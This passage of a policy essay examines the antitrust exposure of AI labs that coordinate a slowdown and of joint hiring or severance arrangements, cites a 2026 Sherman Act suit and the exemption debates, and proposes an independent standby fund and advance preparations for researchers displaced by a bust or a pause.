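In the 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and other companies agreed not to approach each other's employees with job offers. They promised to stop after the US Justice Department took action in 2010. Their employees then sued on behalf of about 64,000 people, arguing that the agreements had held down pay. The companies settled for a total of $435 million, or about $6,800 per person before legal fees. AI researchers earn far more, so a similar agreement between laboratories could lead to much larger claims. The CMA, the UK's competition authority, noted in its response to the government's working paper that British competition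 law also applies to recruitment and pay.

An agreement to slow AI development raises the same problem with customers. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements between competitors. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and a court order, and that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements.

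In an essay on September 12, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and a colleague confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers suing the companies treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

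Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the subscribers who are suing accept each company's right to slow down by itself and object only to an agreement among the companies. The subscribers may well lose, because agreeing in public that slower would be safer isn't obviously the same as agreeing to delay a product. Even so, the case gives companies a reason to avoid joint plans for a slowdown and for the staff it would displace.

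A good motive might not help the companies in court. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason safety benefits may not excuse a restraint on competition.

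Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By the autumn, an exemption had become politically difficult. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a personal capacity that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also consider the request a ruse, but propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

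Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an antitrust exemption and preferred official guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter would help, but it doesn't stop customers or employees from suing. Under a 1984 law, companies that register a joint research project face only ordinary damages in those suits instead of triple damages. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

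An independent fund is probably the safest way for companies to support displaced researchers. Each company could decide how much to give, while the fund chose its own recipients and pay rates. Companies shouldn't agree with each other on severance pay or exchange lists of people to avoid hiring. A pause ordered by law would remove most of the difficulty of slowing down together, since companies would be obeying the government rather than following an agreement among themselves. Agreements about hiring would still be risky.

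### What to prepare in advance

Some measures fit a bust better than a pause, and most would arrive too late if nobody had prepared them:

| Measure | In a bust | In a pause | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency grants | Useful within weeks | Useful within weeks | Money and simple eligibility rules |
| Long-term research pay | For people with few other offers | For most people who invent training methods | A budget, reviewers and a list of permitted projects |
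| Job matching and retraining | For the broader technical workforce | For jobs that remain legal | A survey of employers |
| Public computing | Cheap if chip prices fall | Only in monitored facilities | Authority to buy surplus chips |
| Longer visa grace period | Urgent | Urgent | A new regulation |
| Paid leave | Only if money is set aside | Possible while companies earn money | Contract terms and a trust fund |
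| Wider export rules | Hard to justify | Easier to justify | Precise definitions of what is secret |
| Competition guidance | Needed for joint schemes | Still needed for agreements about staff | Answers from the authorities |

The ISTC opened more than two years after its founders announced it. If AI researchers had to wait that long, a foreign researcher's 60-day grace period would end long before the first payment, and many secrets would already have reached new employers or gone out of date. George Soros's foundation did better in the 1990s with small emergency grants, because it didn't first try to work out who was dangerous. A standby fund that could give 2,000 people three months' pay at $300,000 a year would need $150 million. Some of that money would go to people who didn't need it, but the fund could check applicants carefully when deciding on longer grants.

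A bust also has no official starting date, so someone has to decide when to release the money. Notices of mass layoffs would be a reasonable trigger, since large employers already have to send them to state governments. Under a pause, the date would be known in advance, and negotiators could make the fund part of the agreement. Governments that relied on researchers to report secret projects would have another reason to include it, because people who lost their careers without compensation might be less willing to help.
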